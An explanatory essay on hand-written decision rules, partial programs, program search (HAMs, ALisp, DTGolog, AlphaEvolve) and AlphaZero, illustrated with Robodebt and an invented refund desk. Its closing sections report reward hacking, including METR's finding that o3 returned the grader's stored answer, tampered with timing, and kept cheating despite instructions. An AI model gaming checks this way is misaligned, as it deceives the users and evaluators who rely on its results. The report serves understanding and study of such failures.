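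Programming mistakes also happen. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a later audit of MiDAS found that the agency had programmed its fraud software incorrectly and had set penalties too low about half the time. Testing the software against the written policy can catch such errors. But the averaging policy itself was wrong, so better testing of the code would only have confirmed that the system was averaging correctly.

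### Getting a written rule struck down

A defender of hand-written policies could reply that people were at least able to find, contest and remove these rules. Robodebt gives that reply some support. In the full judgment, Justice Murphy (2021) declared a debt decision invalid if it met four conditions, in summary: the benefit depended on fortnightly income, the government assumed that the person had earned more than she reported, its only evidence for this was tax data, and it had reached the figure by averaging.

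Anybody can apply that test to a file. It covers hundreds of thousands of decisions without a separate trial for each, and it identifies the debts the government has to cancel. If a trained network had produced the debts, the applicants' lawyers might have had no averaging step to point to. They could still have shown that the results were wrong, but would have had more trouble showing that the same fault caused them all.

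Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It later announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) that its new practices were part of an agreement with the people suing it in federal court.

But both rules had already done most of their damage. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 and continued for almost three more years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected income averaging in many decisions during that time. Those decisions helped the people who had appealed, but the government kept applying the rule to everyone else. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) mentions dishonesty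 and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

A bad rule can last much longer than that. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes income apportionment, a related Australian practice that produced A$4.31 billion of unlawful debts affecting almost three million people. The government says people had owed those debts for an average of 19 years.

A readable rule doesn't help much if the people it affects never see it. In Michigan, state auditors found in 2016 that the state's unemployment agency needed to do more to tell people why it was accusing them of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain their automated decisions in plain language, open their business rules to independent experts and give people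 a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that the tribunal publish its important first-instance decisions on social security, so that one person's successful appeal could help others.

The refund desk could easily follow the same advice. It could tell the gravy-boat customer that the shop stops accepting claims 30 days after purchase, instead of just "claim declined", which gives him no reason to dispute. He could then reply that the box was under a Christmas tree, though this would help only if somebody at the shop reads the reply and has the authority to overrule rule 1.

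## Programs that leave some choices open

The manager of the refund desk wrote seven rules, but she was probably surer of some than of others. She knows she wants a person to look at any order of $50 or more, but she is less sure that half the price is a fair refund for a chipped bowl that is still usable. A partial program lets her write the first rule herself and leave the refund amount for the chipped bowl to a search. Robot programmers worked this way in the 1990s, and some systems that now use language models to discover algorithms divide the work similarly.

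### Hierarchical abstract machines

Parr and Russell built their partial programs out of finite-state machines, like the ones in Brooks's robots, but with some of the decisions missing. A *hierarchical abstract machine*, or HAM, is a set of machines that can call one another. Their states come in four types:

- An *action state* carries out an action in the world.
- A *call state* runs another machine as a subroutine.
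- A *choice state* offers several next states and leaves open which one to take.
- A *stop state* ends the machine and returns control to the machine that called it.

A HAM without choice states is a complete hand-written policy. A HAM that offers every action at every step restricts nothing.

Parr and Russell tested the idea on a simulated robot in a maze of hallways, with about 3,600 states. The robot can move up, down, left or right. It goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and at a right angle to it otherwise. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 5, and the discount factor is 0.999.

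Their HAM for this maze has three levels. At the top level, a choice state selects one of the four directions whenever the robot comes to a corner or an intersection. The middle level moves the robot along the hallway, and when an obstacle blocks the way, another choice state selects one of four strategies for getting past it. Two back away and two follow the wall. The bottom level turns each strategy into individual moves.

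The programmers knew how to follow a wall, so they wrote that part. They left open when to follow it, because the right choice depends on the obstacle. A robot that follows the wall gets stuck at some concave obstacles. Backing away works everywhere in this maze but can waste time.

To find the best way to fill the gaps, Parr and Russell combined the program and the maze into one larger decision process. Each state pairs a state of the maze with a state of the program, such as "the robot is on this square, and the program is at the obstacle choice". When the program is at an action state, only one action is possible, and the maze responds with its usual probabilities and rewards. When the program is at a choice state, choosing an option changes only the program's position and earns no reward itself.

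This combined process could be enormous, since it can have a state for every pair of maze state and program state. But many pairs never occur, and in most of the others the program has no choice to make. Parr and Russell proved that a solver can drop every pair except the choice points and treat everything between one choice and the next as a single step. The result is a *semi-Markov* decision process, an MDP whose steps can take different lengths of time. Its optimal policy is the best one that the HAM allows for the original maze.

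The partial program for the refund desk handles 32 possible files but has only eight choice points, with three actions at each, so a learner has 24 values to estimate. If all five actions were open on all 32 files, it would have 160 values to estimate.

The guarantee covers only the policies that the program allows. Within that set it is strong, because the solver calculates the true expected value of running the policy in the maze, which many approximate methods can't guarantee. It doesn't show how much better a policy outside the set might be.

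### Learning only at the choice points

The solver needs the maze's probabilities in advance. A robot without them can learn by trial and error, and a standard method for this is *Q-learning*. For every state *s* and action *a*, it stores an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the expected discounted reward from taking *a* in *s* and choosing well afterwards. After each step, it slightly adjusts the estimate for the action just taken, using the reward received and the state reached.

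Parr and Russell's version, HAMQ-learning, stores estimates only for the choice points. Between choices the program runs by itself, while the learner keeps two running totals: *r*_c, the discounted reward since the last choice, and β_c, the discount that has built up since then. They start at 0 and 1. After each step with reward *r* and discount β, the learner updates them in this order:

*r*_c ← *r*_c + β_c *r*

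β_c ← β β_c

When the program reaches another choice point, the learner revises its estimate for the previous choice, *a*:

Q([*s*_c, *m*_c], *a*) ← Q([*s*_c, *m*_c], *a*) + α [*r*_c + β_c V([*t*, *n*]) − Q([*s*_c, *m*_c], *a*)]

Here *s*_c and *m*_c are the states of the world and the machine at the previous choice, and *t* and *n* are their current states. V is the value of the best option at the new choice point, and α is the step size, which sets how far the estimate moves. The two totals then go back to 0 and 1.

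For example, suppose the robot chooses to back away from an obstacle and takes three steps before its next choice. It earns rewards of 0, 0 and 5 on those steps, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| After step | Reward | *r*_c | β_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.05 | 0.729 |

If the new choice point has a value of 10, backing away was worth 4.05 + 0.729 × 10 = 11.34. The old estimate was 6, so with a step size of 0.5, the new estimate is 6 + 0.5 × (11.34 − 6) = 8.67.

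Ordinary Q-learning would have made three small updates, one for each of three states. The reward of 5 would at first have changed only the estimate for the last state, and the robot would have had to pass that way again before the reward affected the estimate for the state where it made its decision.

In the maze, the planner solved the reduced problem in 185 seconds, against 4,544 seconds for the original. Building the reduced problem took another 866 seconds, so the total was a little under a quarter of the original time. Solving the original problem produced the optimal policy for the maze, while solving the reduced one produced the best policy that the HAM allowed, which Parr and Russell call good.

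The difference was larger for learning. HAMQ-learning took 270,000 steps to reach a level that Q-learning reached after 9,000,000, and Q-learning was still behind after 20,000,000. Q-learning rules nothing out, so it should eventually do at least as well, but few robots could withstand that many collisions with walls.

Parr and Russell say that the speedup reflects the knowledge they put into the HAM. The program for this maze had 37 machines, and the 185 seconds do not include the time it took to design them.

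### The robot that stayed in the mail room

In *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell made such programs shorter by adding parameters, memory and interrupts, and seven machines were then enough for the maze. They also wrote a program for a harder job, in which a simulated robot delivers mail, patrols four places where small rewards sometimes turn up, recharges its battery and cleans its camera lens. The problem has 38,400 states, but the program left 7,816 choice points, and the learner had to estimate 15,800 values instead of 307,200.

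Andre and Russell had assumed that the robot should patrol whenever there was no mail. But the rewards they had set penalized late mail so heavily that the best policy was to wait in the mail room. The learner found this policy even though the program contained no instruction to wait. The routine for travelling to a given place left the route open, and the learner filled it in so that the robot stayed where it was.

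They then changed the program so that the travel routine had to reach its destination. The robot patrolled as they had originally intended, but its policy scored worse.

If the rewards were right, the tighter program was a mistake because it ruled out the best policy. But if somebody wanted those four places checked for intruders, the rewards were wrong and the restriction made up for it. The learning curves look the same in both cases. Andre and Russell suggest treating such surprises as part of debugging, by looking at what the learner did with the open choices and then adjusting the program.

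They could see what was lost to the restriction because they had run the robot with and without it. Normally nobody runs the looser version. At the refund desk, the manager's partial program allows three actions on a recent order under $50: pay in full, pay half or ask for a photo. She left out calling a person because small orders didn't seem worth a clerk's time.

Suppose 30% of claims are false when a customer with a $40 order sends a photo of a smashed item but has already made a claim that year. Paying these claims in full wastes an average of $12 each. Paying half wastes only $6, but suppose it also loses $10 a claim in business from honest customers who never come back. Another photo wouldn't help separate the true claims from the false ones, but a clerk could do so with a phone call that costs $5.

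The search will settle on paying in full, and its output will correctly show that this is the best of the three actions. It will never try the phone call, so no record will show that the shop is losing $7 a claim. This is a restriction loss, meaning value lost because the manager's program ruled out the best policy, and more data won't reduce it.

### A taxi program in ALisp

Andre and Russell went on to build their notation into the programming language Lisp, and they called the result ALisp. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, use it to program a taxi that serves passengers on a grid. Simplified a little, the program looks like this:

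```
(defun serve ()
  (fetch (choose-arg (people-waiting)))
  (deliver))

(defun fetch (person)
  (drive-to (location-of person))
  (action 'pickup))

(defun deliver ()
  (drive-to (destination-of-rider))
  (action 'dropoff))

(defun drive-to (place)
  (loop until (equal place (taxi-square))
    do (with-choice (direction '(N S E W))
         (action direction))))
```

The program uses `choose-arg` to leave open which waiting person to serve and `with-choice` to leave open which way to drive at each square. Everything else is ordinary code. The taxi always fetches a person before delivering anyone, and it never tries to pick somebody up from an empty square.

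Neither open choice is easy to write a rule for by hand. A passenger who pays well may want to go to a far corner of the grid, where the taxi will be badly placed for the next job. The best choice depends on the fares, the distances and where new passengers tend to appear, so it makes sense to learn it.

The fixed part is easy to write but can go out of date. If somebody adds a fuel gauge and a petrol station to the model, this program still has no line that sends the taxi to fill up, and learning cannot add one.

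### Good parts and a bad whole

Unlike a flat list of rules, a program with subroutines gives the search two possible goals. It could choose the best policy for each subroutine separately or the best combination for the whole program, and the results can differ.

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, has good reasons for treating the subroutines separately. In his own taxi problem, every action costs 1 and delivering the passenger earns 20. Suppose the passenger is one square away, and the trip from there takes seven moves. Fetching costs 2 (a move and a pickup), delivering costs 8 (seven moves and a dropoff), and so the job is worth 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ stores this value in pieces:

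- −1 for the first move
- 0 for finishing the drive after that move
- −1 for finishing the fetch, which takes only the pickup
- 12 for finishing the job, which is 20 − 8

Each piece belongs to one subroutine, and each subroutine can ignore much of the situation. For example, while the taxi drives to a given square, it doesn't matter whether it has a passenger. The learner can therefore learn to drive once and use the result for both fetching and delivering.

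In exchange, the driving routine's choices no longer depend on what happens after it ends. Dietterich calls a policy *recursively optimal* if each subroutine does the best it can, given how the subroutines below it behave. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total reward of any policy the program allows. HAMQ-learning finds a hierarchically optimal policy, while MAXQ's learning algorithm finds a recursively optimal one.

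His example is a robot that starts in a room with two doors and has to reach a goal in the next room. Each move costs 1. One subroutine gets the robot out of the first room, and another takes it to the goal. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot stands three moves from the upper door and two from the lower one.

| Exit | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
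|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The first subroutine only has to leave the room, so it takes the lower exit. The second then takes the shortest route from a bad starting point. Each is optimal for its own task, but the robot makes eight moves instead of five. The program allows the five-move route, but the learner missed it because of how the programmer scored the first subroutine.

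The programmer can fix this by adding a penalty of 2 for leaving by the upper exit and 6 for leaving by the lower one. But then she has to know how good each exit is before the robot has learned anything. Dietterich used a cruder scheme in his experiments. A subroutine received no penalty for ending in a state that counted as success, and a large fixed penalty, such as 100, for ending in any other state.

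Even the definition of "finished" can cause a failure. If the robot can also move west, the programmer might define the second subroutine as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares, the nearest way to finish is then to go back through a door, so the robot walks back and forth between the two rooms forever.

Marthi and colleagues describe the problem as a missing part of a choice's value. That value has three parts: the reward while carrying out the choice, the reward from then until the current subroutine ends, and the reward after that. MAXQ learns the first two. ALisp adds the third, which is hard to learn because it can depend on almost everything that happens later. In their test, on a 6 × 6 grid with two passengers, a learner without the third part learned a slightly worse policy because it took generous passengers to remote places too often.

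They solve this by having each routine give the subroutine it calls a value for each way that subroutine could end. In the two-room example, the robot would learn from the main program that the upper exit is worth 4 more than the lower one, so the programmer wouldn't have to guess.

### Golog and a planner that fills the gaps

A planner can also fill the open choices when it needs them, using a model of what each action does. Golog, a language for writing such programs, has the usual sequences, conditions, loops and procedures, plus two constructs that leave a choice open: "do this or that" and "pick a value for *x*, then do this with it". The Golog interpreter searches for choices that let the program run to the end. One museum used Golog for the high-level control of a tour-guide robot.

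Some ways of finishing a program are better than others, and actions can fail, so an interpreter needs to do more than find a way to reach the end. In *Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus*, Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues therefore added probabilities and rewards to make DTGolog. At each open choice, the interpreter calculates the expected value of every option, looking ahead a fixed number of steps, and keeps the best. The resulting program has no open choices left, but it includes conditions for whatever might happen, such as "if Ray was in, go to Craig next".

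The interpreter also calculates how likely the program is to run to completion. It won't pick an option that is certain to fail if another has some chance of success, even if the failing option has a higher expected reward. Without this rule, a planner could sometimes earn a high reward by abandoning the program.

Boutilier and colleagues used DTGolog on a real robot that delivered mail in their office building. People might be out when it arrived, and some had higher priority than others. The program amounts to this:

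```
while someone has mail waiting and the robot hasn't tried them yet:
    choose such a person
    deliver their mail
```

The steps of each delivery (collect the mail, drive to the office, hand it over and return) are ordinary code, and only the order of the deliveries is left open. When the researchers lowered the probability that high-priority Ray was in his office, the same program put Craig first. If the order had been written by hand, somebody would have had to notice the change and edit the list.

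Leaving only that one choice open made the planning possible. With five people and seven locations, the full problem has more than 2.7 billion states.

| What the program leaves open | People served | Planning time | Chance of completing the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | Barely one | About 1 minute | Not given |
| Order of deliveries | 3 | About 1 second | 94% |
| Order of deliveries | 4 | About 9 seconds | 93% |
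| Order of deliveries | 5 | About 6 minutes | 88% |

A program that also fixed the order would need no search, while one that left every action open would be ordinary planning. Even with a single open choice, planning time can grow quickly. Going from four people to five made it about 40 times longer.

This program has restrictions that are easy to overlook. For example, the robot serves one person at a time, so it never considers taking two people's mail to neighbouring offices in one trip. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this does no harm if the robot can carry only one item, and may be worth accepting even if it can carry more, because the planning is so much faster.

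The program also allows only one attempt per person. The researchers added that condition to stop the robot from returning repeatedly to an empty office, but it means that Ray gets no mail if he is briefly out when the robot comes.

### Filling in code

In the programs described so far, people listed the options for every open choice, whether four directions or five colleagues. A search can also fill a gap in a program with code that nobody listed.

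In *program sketching*, a programmer writes a program with holes and a test that the finished program must pass, and a solver fills the holes. Suppose the program is `x * ??`, where `??` is the hole, and the result must equal `x + x + x` for every whole number *x*. The solver starts with one test case, *x* = 0. Any number in the hole passes, and the solver tries 7. A checker looks for an input where 7 fails and finds *x* = 1. The solver now has two test cases and tries 3, and the checker can't find a counterexample. For real programs, the holes are bigger and the checker may cover only inputs up to a certain size, but the solver and checker alternate in the same way.

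Sketching needs a test with a right answer. Many problems, such as planning a delivery route, have only better and worse answers. For these problems, people write an *evaluator*, code that scores each candidate program. Google DeepMind (2025) dates the use of this approach with language models to FunSearch, its own 2023 system. In FunSearch, a language model wrote versions of a single function, an evaluator ran and scored them, and the better ones were added to later prompts as examples.

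*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, also called AlphaEvolve, as a large extension of the same idea. FunSearch evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python, needed each evaluation to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, and used millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines in any programming language, run evaluations for hours on many machines, and work with thousands of samples.

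The user of AlphaEvolve supplies a working program and marks the blocks that the system may rewrite. The unmarked code is the skeleton. A version for the refund desk might begin like this:

```
def handle(claim):
    if claim.days_since_purchase >= 30:
        return "refuse"
    if claim.price >= 50:
        return "call a person"
    # the search may rewrite from here
    return "pay in full"
    # to here
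```

The marked block can start out as crude as this one. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs with their scores. In each round it puts one of these programs into a prompt, along with some others for inspiration. A language model proposes changes to the marked blocks. The evaluator runs the changed program, and the result goes into the database. To save time, the user can set easy tests first, so that only promising programs reach the slower ones.

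A marked block leaves much more open than a choice point with three options. The block in the refund desk's program could end up returning "refuse" or "pay double", because neither of the lines above it limits what the block returns. If the manager wants to allow only three actions, her skeleton has to check the block's output.

She would also need an evaluator. The obvious one would replay old claims and score the results, but the shop never found out whether the customers it refused were honest. The system works best on problems where a computer can judge every answer, and Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are out of its reach.

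### Forty-eight multiplications

Matrix multiplication is a problem of that kind. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) by the school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

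AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard program that searches for multiplication methods by numerical optimisation, and it evolved a better one, which found the method. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and scored it by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The improved program was the product of 15 successive changes.

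A numerical search produces coefficients such as 0.4999998, but an approximate method isn't a proof. The evaluator therefore rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number to make sure the method was exact.

A method consists of 48 products, each of a combination of entries from the first matrix and a combination from the second, and a recipe for adding the products together. A computer checks the method by multiplying everything out and comparing 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. Whoever runs the check doesn't have to trust the language model or understand the program it evolved.

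Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) have since gone further in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which gives a method whose coefficients are all ordinary fractions, so it doesn't need complex numbers.

The record covers only methods that can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices by treating blocks as entries, as Strassen's can. According to *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the mathematics software Maple, a method from 1970 needs only 46 multiplications. But that method relies on *ab* being equal to *ba*, which is true of numbers but not generally of matrices. Novikov and colleagues mention in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed but cannot be applied repeatedly in this way.

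The score also counts only multiplications and treats additions as free. A method with a lower count won't necessarily run faster on a computer.

Rounding made the check exact, but it also ruled out any method that needed a coefficient such as one third or √2, however few multiplications the method used. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets the problem of finding a method with 47 or fewer multiplications, and allows a much wider range of coefficients, including √2, with a way to certify them exactly. If the only such methods need coefficients that rounding would change, AlphaEvolve's original evaluator would have rejected them all.

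Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Users can also add scores from a language model for qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity. These scores are subjective ratings that can't be checked by calculation.

### After AlphaEvolve

Other groups soon built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. The second comparison is more informative because all three systems ran with the same budget, while AlphaEvolve's figures came from Google's own runs.

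Google now sells AlphaEvolve to businesses. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview, and according to a later note on the post, the service became generally available in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists results from its first year, such as delivery routes for the logistics company FM Logistic that are 10.4% more efficient than its previous ones. These are Google's own figures, and outsiders can't check them as easily as they can check the 48-multiplication algorithm.

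The people who use these systems still have to write the skeleton and the evaluator, which can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve on scientific problems. They spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions, although in principle they only had to supply a problem description, a simple program and a way to score the results.

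## Stating only a goal and letting the system search

The experts who used AlphaEvolve had to write a skeleton as well as a score. The manager of the refund desk could drop the skeleton, tell the desk to keep honest customers satisfied at the lowest cost, and leave the policy to a search. She would have no rules to maintain, but she would still have to decide which actions the desk can take, which proxy score the search maximises, when the search stops, and how much computing it can use.

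People made the same decisions for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the chess settings. The refund desk's settings are invented.

| Decision | AlphaZero at chess | Refund desk |
|---|---|---|
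| Actions | The legal moves, from a list of 4,672 possible ones | Pay in full, pay half, ask for a photo, refuse, call a person |
| Proxy score | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | Refunds, staff time and star ratings, each with a weight |
| Stopping rule | Stop training after 700,000 steps | Stop when the score hasn't improved for a week |
| Search budget | 800 simulations before each move in training | 10,000 simulated claims a night |

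Even the chess score contains a small human decision. Some games last very long, so the researchers set a maximum length and counted any longer game as a draw.

### Search in training and search during play

AlphaZero searches both while it trains and while it plays. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of the result. Before each move in a training game, the program runs 800 simulations of possible continuations, favouring moves it has tried less often and moves the network rates highly. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than *p*.

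The game ends with a result *z*. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ_*a* π_*a* log *p*_*a* + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player won, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the simulations. If 90% of the simulations went to one move and 10% to another, a network that gave each move 50% gets a penalty of 0.69, while one that gave them 90% and 10% gets 0.33. The last term discourages large weights. The next games use the adjusted network, so the simulations improve and give the network better move probabilities to train on.

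After training, the weights stay fixed, but the program still runs simulations before each move. Someone who wants to know why it moved a knight can look up how many simulations explored that move and what value they gave it. But those values come from the network, which contains no code about knights.

The refund desk has the same difficulty. If a planner chose to ask for a photo, the manager could see in its log that asking scored 3.2 and paying at once scored 2.9. If a trained network refused the claim by itself, she would find only its weights. She could change one fact in the claim file and see whether the decision changed, but there would be no equivalent of rule 1 for her to find or rewrite.

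### The Bitter Lesson

The main argument for accepting this loss comes from the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that make use of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge throughout 70 years of AI research. In his account, researchers repeatedly build what they know into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually somebody overtakes them with search or learning on a much larger scale.

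His explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if the amount they have is fixed. With a fixed amount, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a slightly longer period than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and a system full of special cases may not be able to use it well.

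Besides chess and Go, Sutton cites speech recognition. In a competition in the 1970s, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants who used statistical methods that did far more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks later replaced those programs.

Sutton's examples are real, but they suit his argument. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scaling keeps outperforming other approaches and asks which problems the lesson covers. In chess, Go and speech recognition, a computer can compare its output with a clear result, such as who won or which words the speaker said. The refund desk often has no such result, and it has much less experience to learn from. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, while a shop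 with 1,000 claims a month would need almost 3,700 years to receive that many claims.

Sutton is advising researchers about what works over decades, and he accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. A manager who needs a working refund desk by next month may reasonably build that knowledge in.

### Chess from hand-written evaluation to Stockfish 19

Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, contained a lot of human knowledge, although Sutton counts its win as a victory for massive search. Silver and colleagues explain that it judged positions by features grandmasters had helped to design, and that the strongest chess programs kept using such features for another two decades.

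The 2016 version of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, calculated the value of a position roughly like this:

*v*(*s*) = *w*₁φ₁(*s*) + *w*₂φ₂(*s*) + *w*₃φ₃(*s*) + …

Each φ is a hand-written feature, such as the pieces on the board, the pawn structure or king safety, and each *w* is its weight. For example, an extra rook might add 5 and an exposed king subtract 1.5, for a total of 3.5. People set some weights by hand and tuned others automatically. Stockfish searched about 70 million positions a second, using many more hand-written rules for which moves to examine first and which to skip.

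AlphaZero used none of these features or rules. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and the fully trained version won 28 games out of 100, drew 72 and lost none. It examined only about 80,000 positions a second, so its advantage came from choosing better positions to examine and judging them better. The same method, with a new network, won 90 games out of 100 against the shogi program Elmo and lost eight.

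DeepMind ran these matches itself, with AlphaZero on four of Google's specialised AI chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. Generating AlphaZero's training games took 5,000 of the AI chips, so the four hours of training are a poor guide to how much computing power anyone else would need to use the method.

People also wrote more of AlphaZero than the phrase "learned from scratch" suggests. They gave it the complete rules of each game, fitted the network's inputs to the board's grid, and wrote the search procedure. The learning method is general, but each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

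Stockfish's developers moved towards learning in stages. In August 2020, they added a neural evaluation alongside the hand-written one, and in 2024 they removed the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1. That version was up to 27 points stronger on the Elo chess rating scale, so it should score about 54% against its predecessor. The developers also changed the network in that release, so the gain doesn't show what effect removing the hand-written evaluation had.

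Stockfish's developers still add chess knowledge, though. For version 18 in 2026, they gave the network new inputs that show which pieces are under threat. They also refined the search and fixed a rare bug involving repeated positions, pins and the special pawn capture called en passant. For version 19, they added inputs for pairs of pawns and trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, rescored with a network from Leela, another chess program. They report gains of up to 46 Elo points for version 18 and 44 for version 19, and say that Stockfish consistently finishes first in computer championships.

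The chess history supports Sutton on evaluation, where learning replaced decades of hand-written work. It gives less support to the idea of a system with no human design. Silver and colleagues expected that some traditional techniques could make AlphaZero stronger.

### High scores that nobody wanted

In chess, the proxy score is close to what people want, since any legal win counts. In other tasks, the score usually leaves something out, and a search can exploit the omission. AI researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score through a strategy its designers did not intend.

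Rogero (2026) collects examples in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. A simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human judge thought the claw had grabbed it. Models meant to find pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

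In a stranger case from 2026, OpenAI had trained a reward model, which scores another model's answers, to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it began to mention these creatures more often, and OpenAI then used some of their output to train later models, which made the mentions even more frequent.

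A person wrote Robodebt's averaging rule, and others could have read it beforehand, but nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule about goblins.

### When more search makes the result worse

If the score is wrong, a better search can produce a worse policy. Suppose the refund desk receives 100 claims for $30 plates, 80 honest and 20 false. Its proxy score is the money it avoids paying in refunds. The only open decision is how many extra photos to ask for, from none to three. The score leaves out the $80 in future business that the shop loses each time an honest customer gives up.

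| Extra photos | False claimants who give up | Honest customers who give up | Proxy score | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | $420 | $260 |
| 2 | 15 | 8 | $690 | $50 |
| 3 | 16 | 20 | $1,080 | −$520 |

A quick search that tries only the first two options picks one extra photo, and the shop gains $260. A thorough search tries all four and picks three extra photos, which costs the shop $520. The thorough search was the better search because it found the highest available score.

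The *specification loss* is the value lost by using the policy with the best proxy score instead of the policy that is actually best. Here it is $260 − (−$520) = $780. The *search loss* is the value of the policy with the best proxy score minus the value of the policy the search found. For the quick search it is −$520 − $260 = −$780, which is negative because the search missed a harmful policy.

However, the manager can't rely on stopping the search early. To know when to stop, she would have to know that the real gain falls after one photo, and if she knew that, she could correct the score instead.

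A more thorough search is more likely to find a bug in the scoring. Suppose one policy in 1,000 triggers a bug that gives it an enormous score. If the search tries *n* policies at random, the chance that it finds at least one such policy is 1 − 0.999^*n*. That is about 1% for 10 policies, 63% for 1,000 and more than 99.99% for 10,000. Once the search finds one, it will keep that policy, because nothing else scores as high.

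Smaller errors in the score can also cause trouble. Silver and colleagues note that the traditional chess search, which picks the best line for each side in turn, carries the biggest evaluation errors up to the final choice. AlphaZero averages over many positions, so errors tend to cancel out, and its play improved with more time per move. Averaging wouldn't have helped the refund desk, because its score was wrong in the same direction for every honest customer who gave up.

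### METR's tests of o3

Ignorance could explain reward hacking by a boat in a video game, since the boat had no concept of a race, but it explains reward hacking by language models less well. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), mostly from OpenAI's o3. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer already stored by the grading software, and interfered with the timing so that the program appeared to run almost instantly.

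METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its cheating did follow the user's intentions.

METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. The percentages that Rogero reproduces from METR's post correspond to these counts:

| Addition to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to reward-hack |
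|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward-hack | 14 of 20 |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

Each row covers 20 runs, so the differences between rows could easily be chance, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem. METR adds that its high-stakes wording may have looked contrived to the model.

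These rates come from a task where cheating was common. Across HCAST, a broad set of METR's tasks, o3 reward-hacked in only 0.7% of runs, although METR may have missed some. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it reward-hacked more than 43 times as often, or in roughly 30% of runs. METR suggests this is partly because the model could read the whole scoring function on those tasks. The tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the cause isn't certain.

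METR had paid people for high scores on its tasks, and it knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Still, the comparison suggests that a system that learns from scores can break a rule most people would follow without being told.

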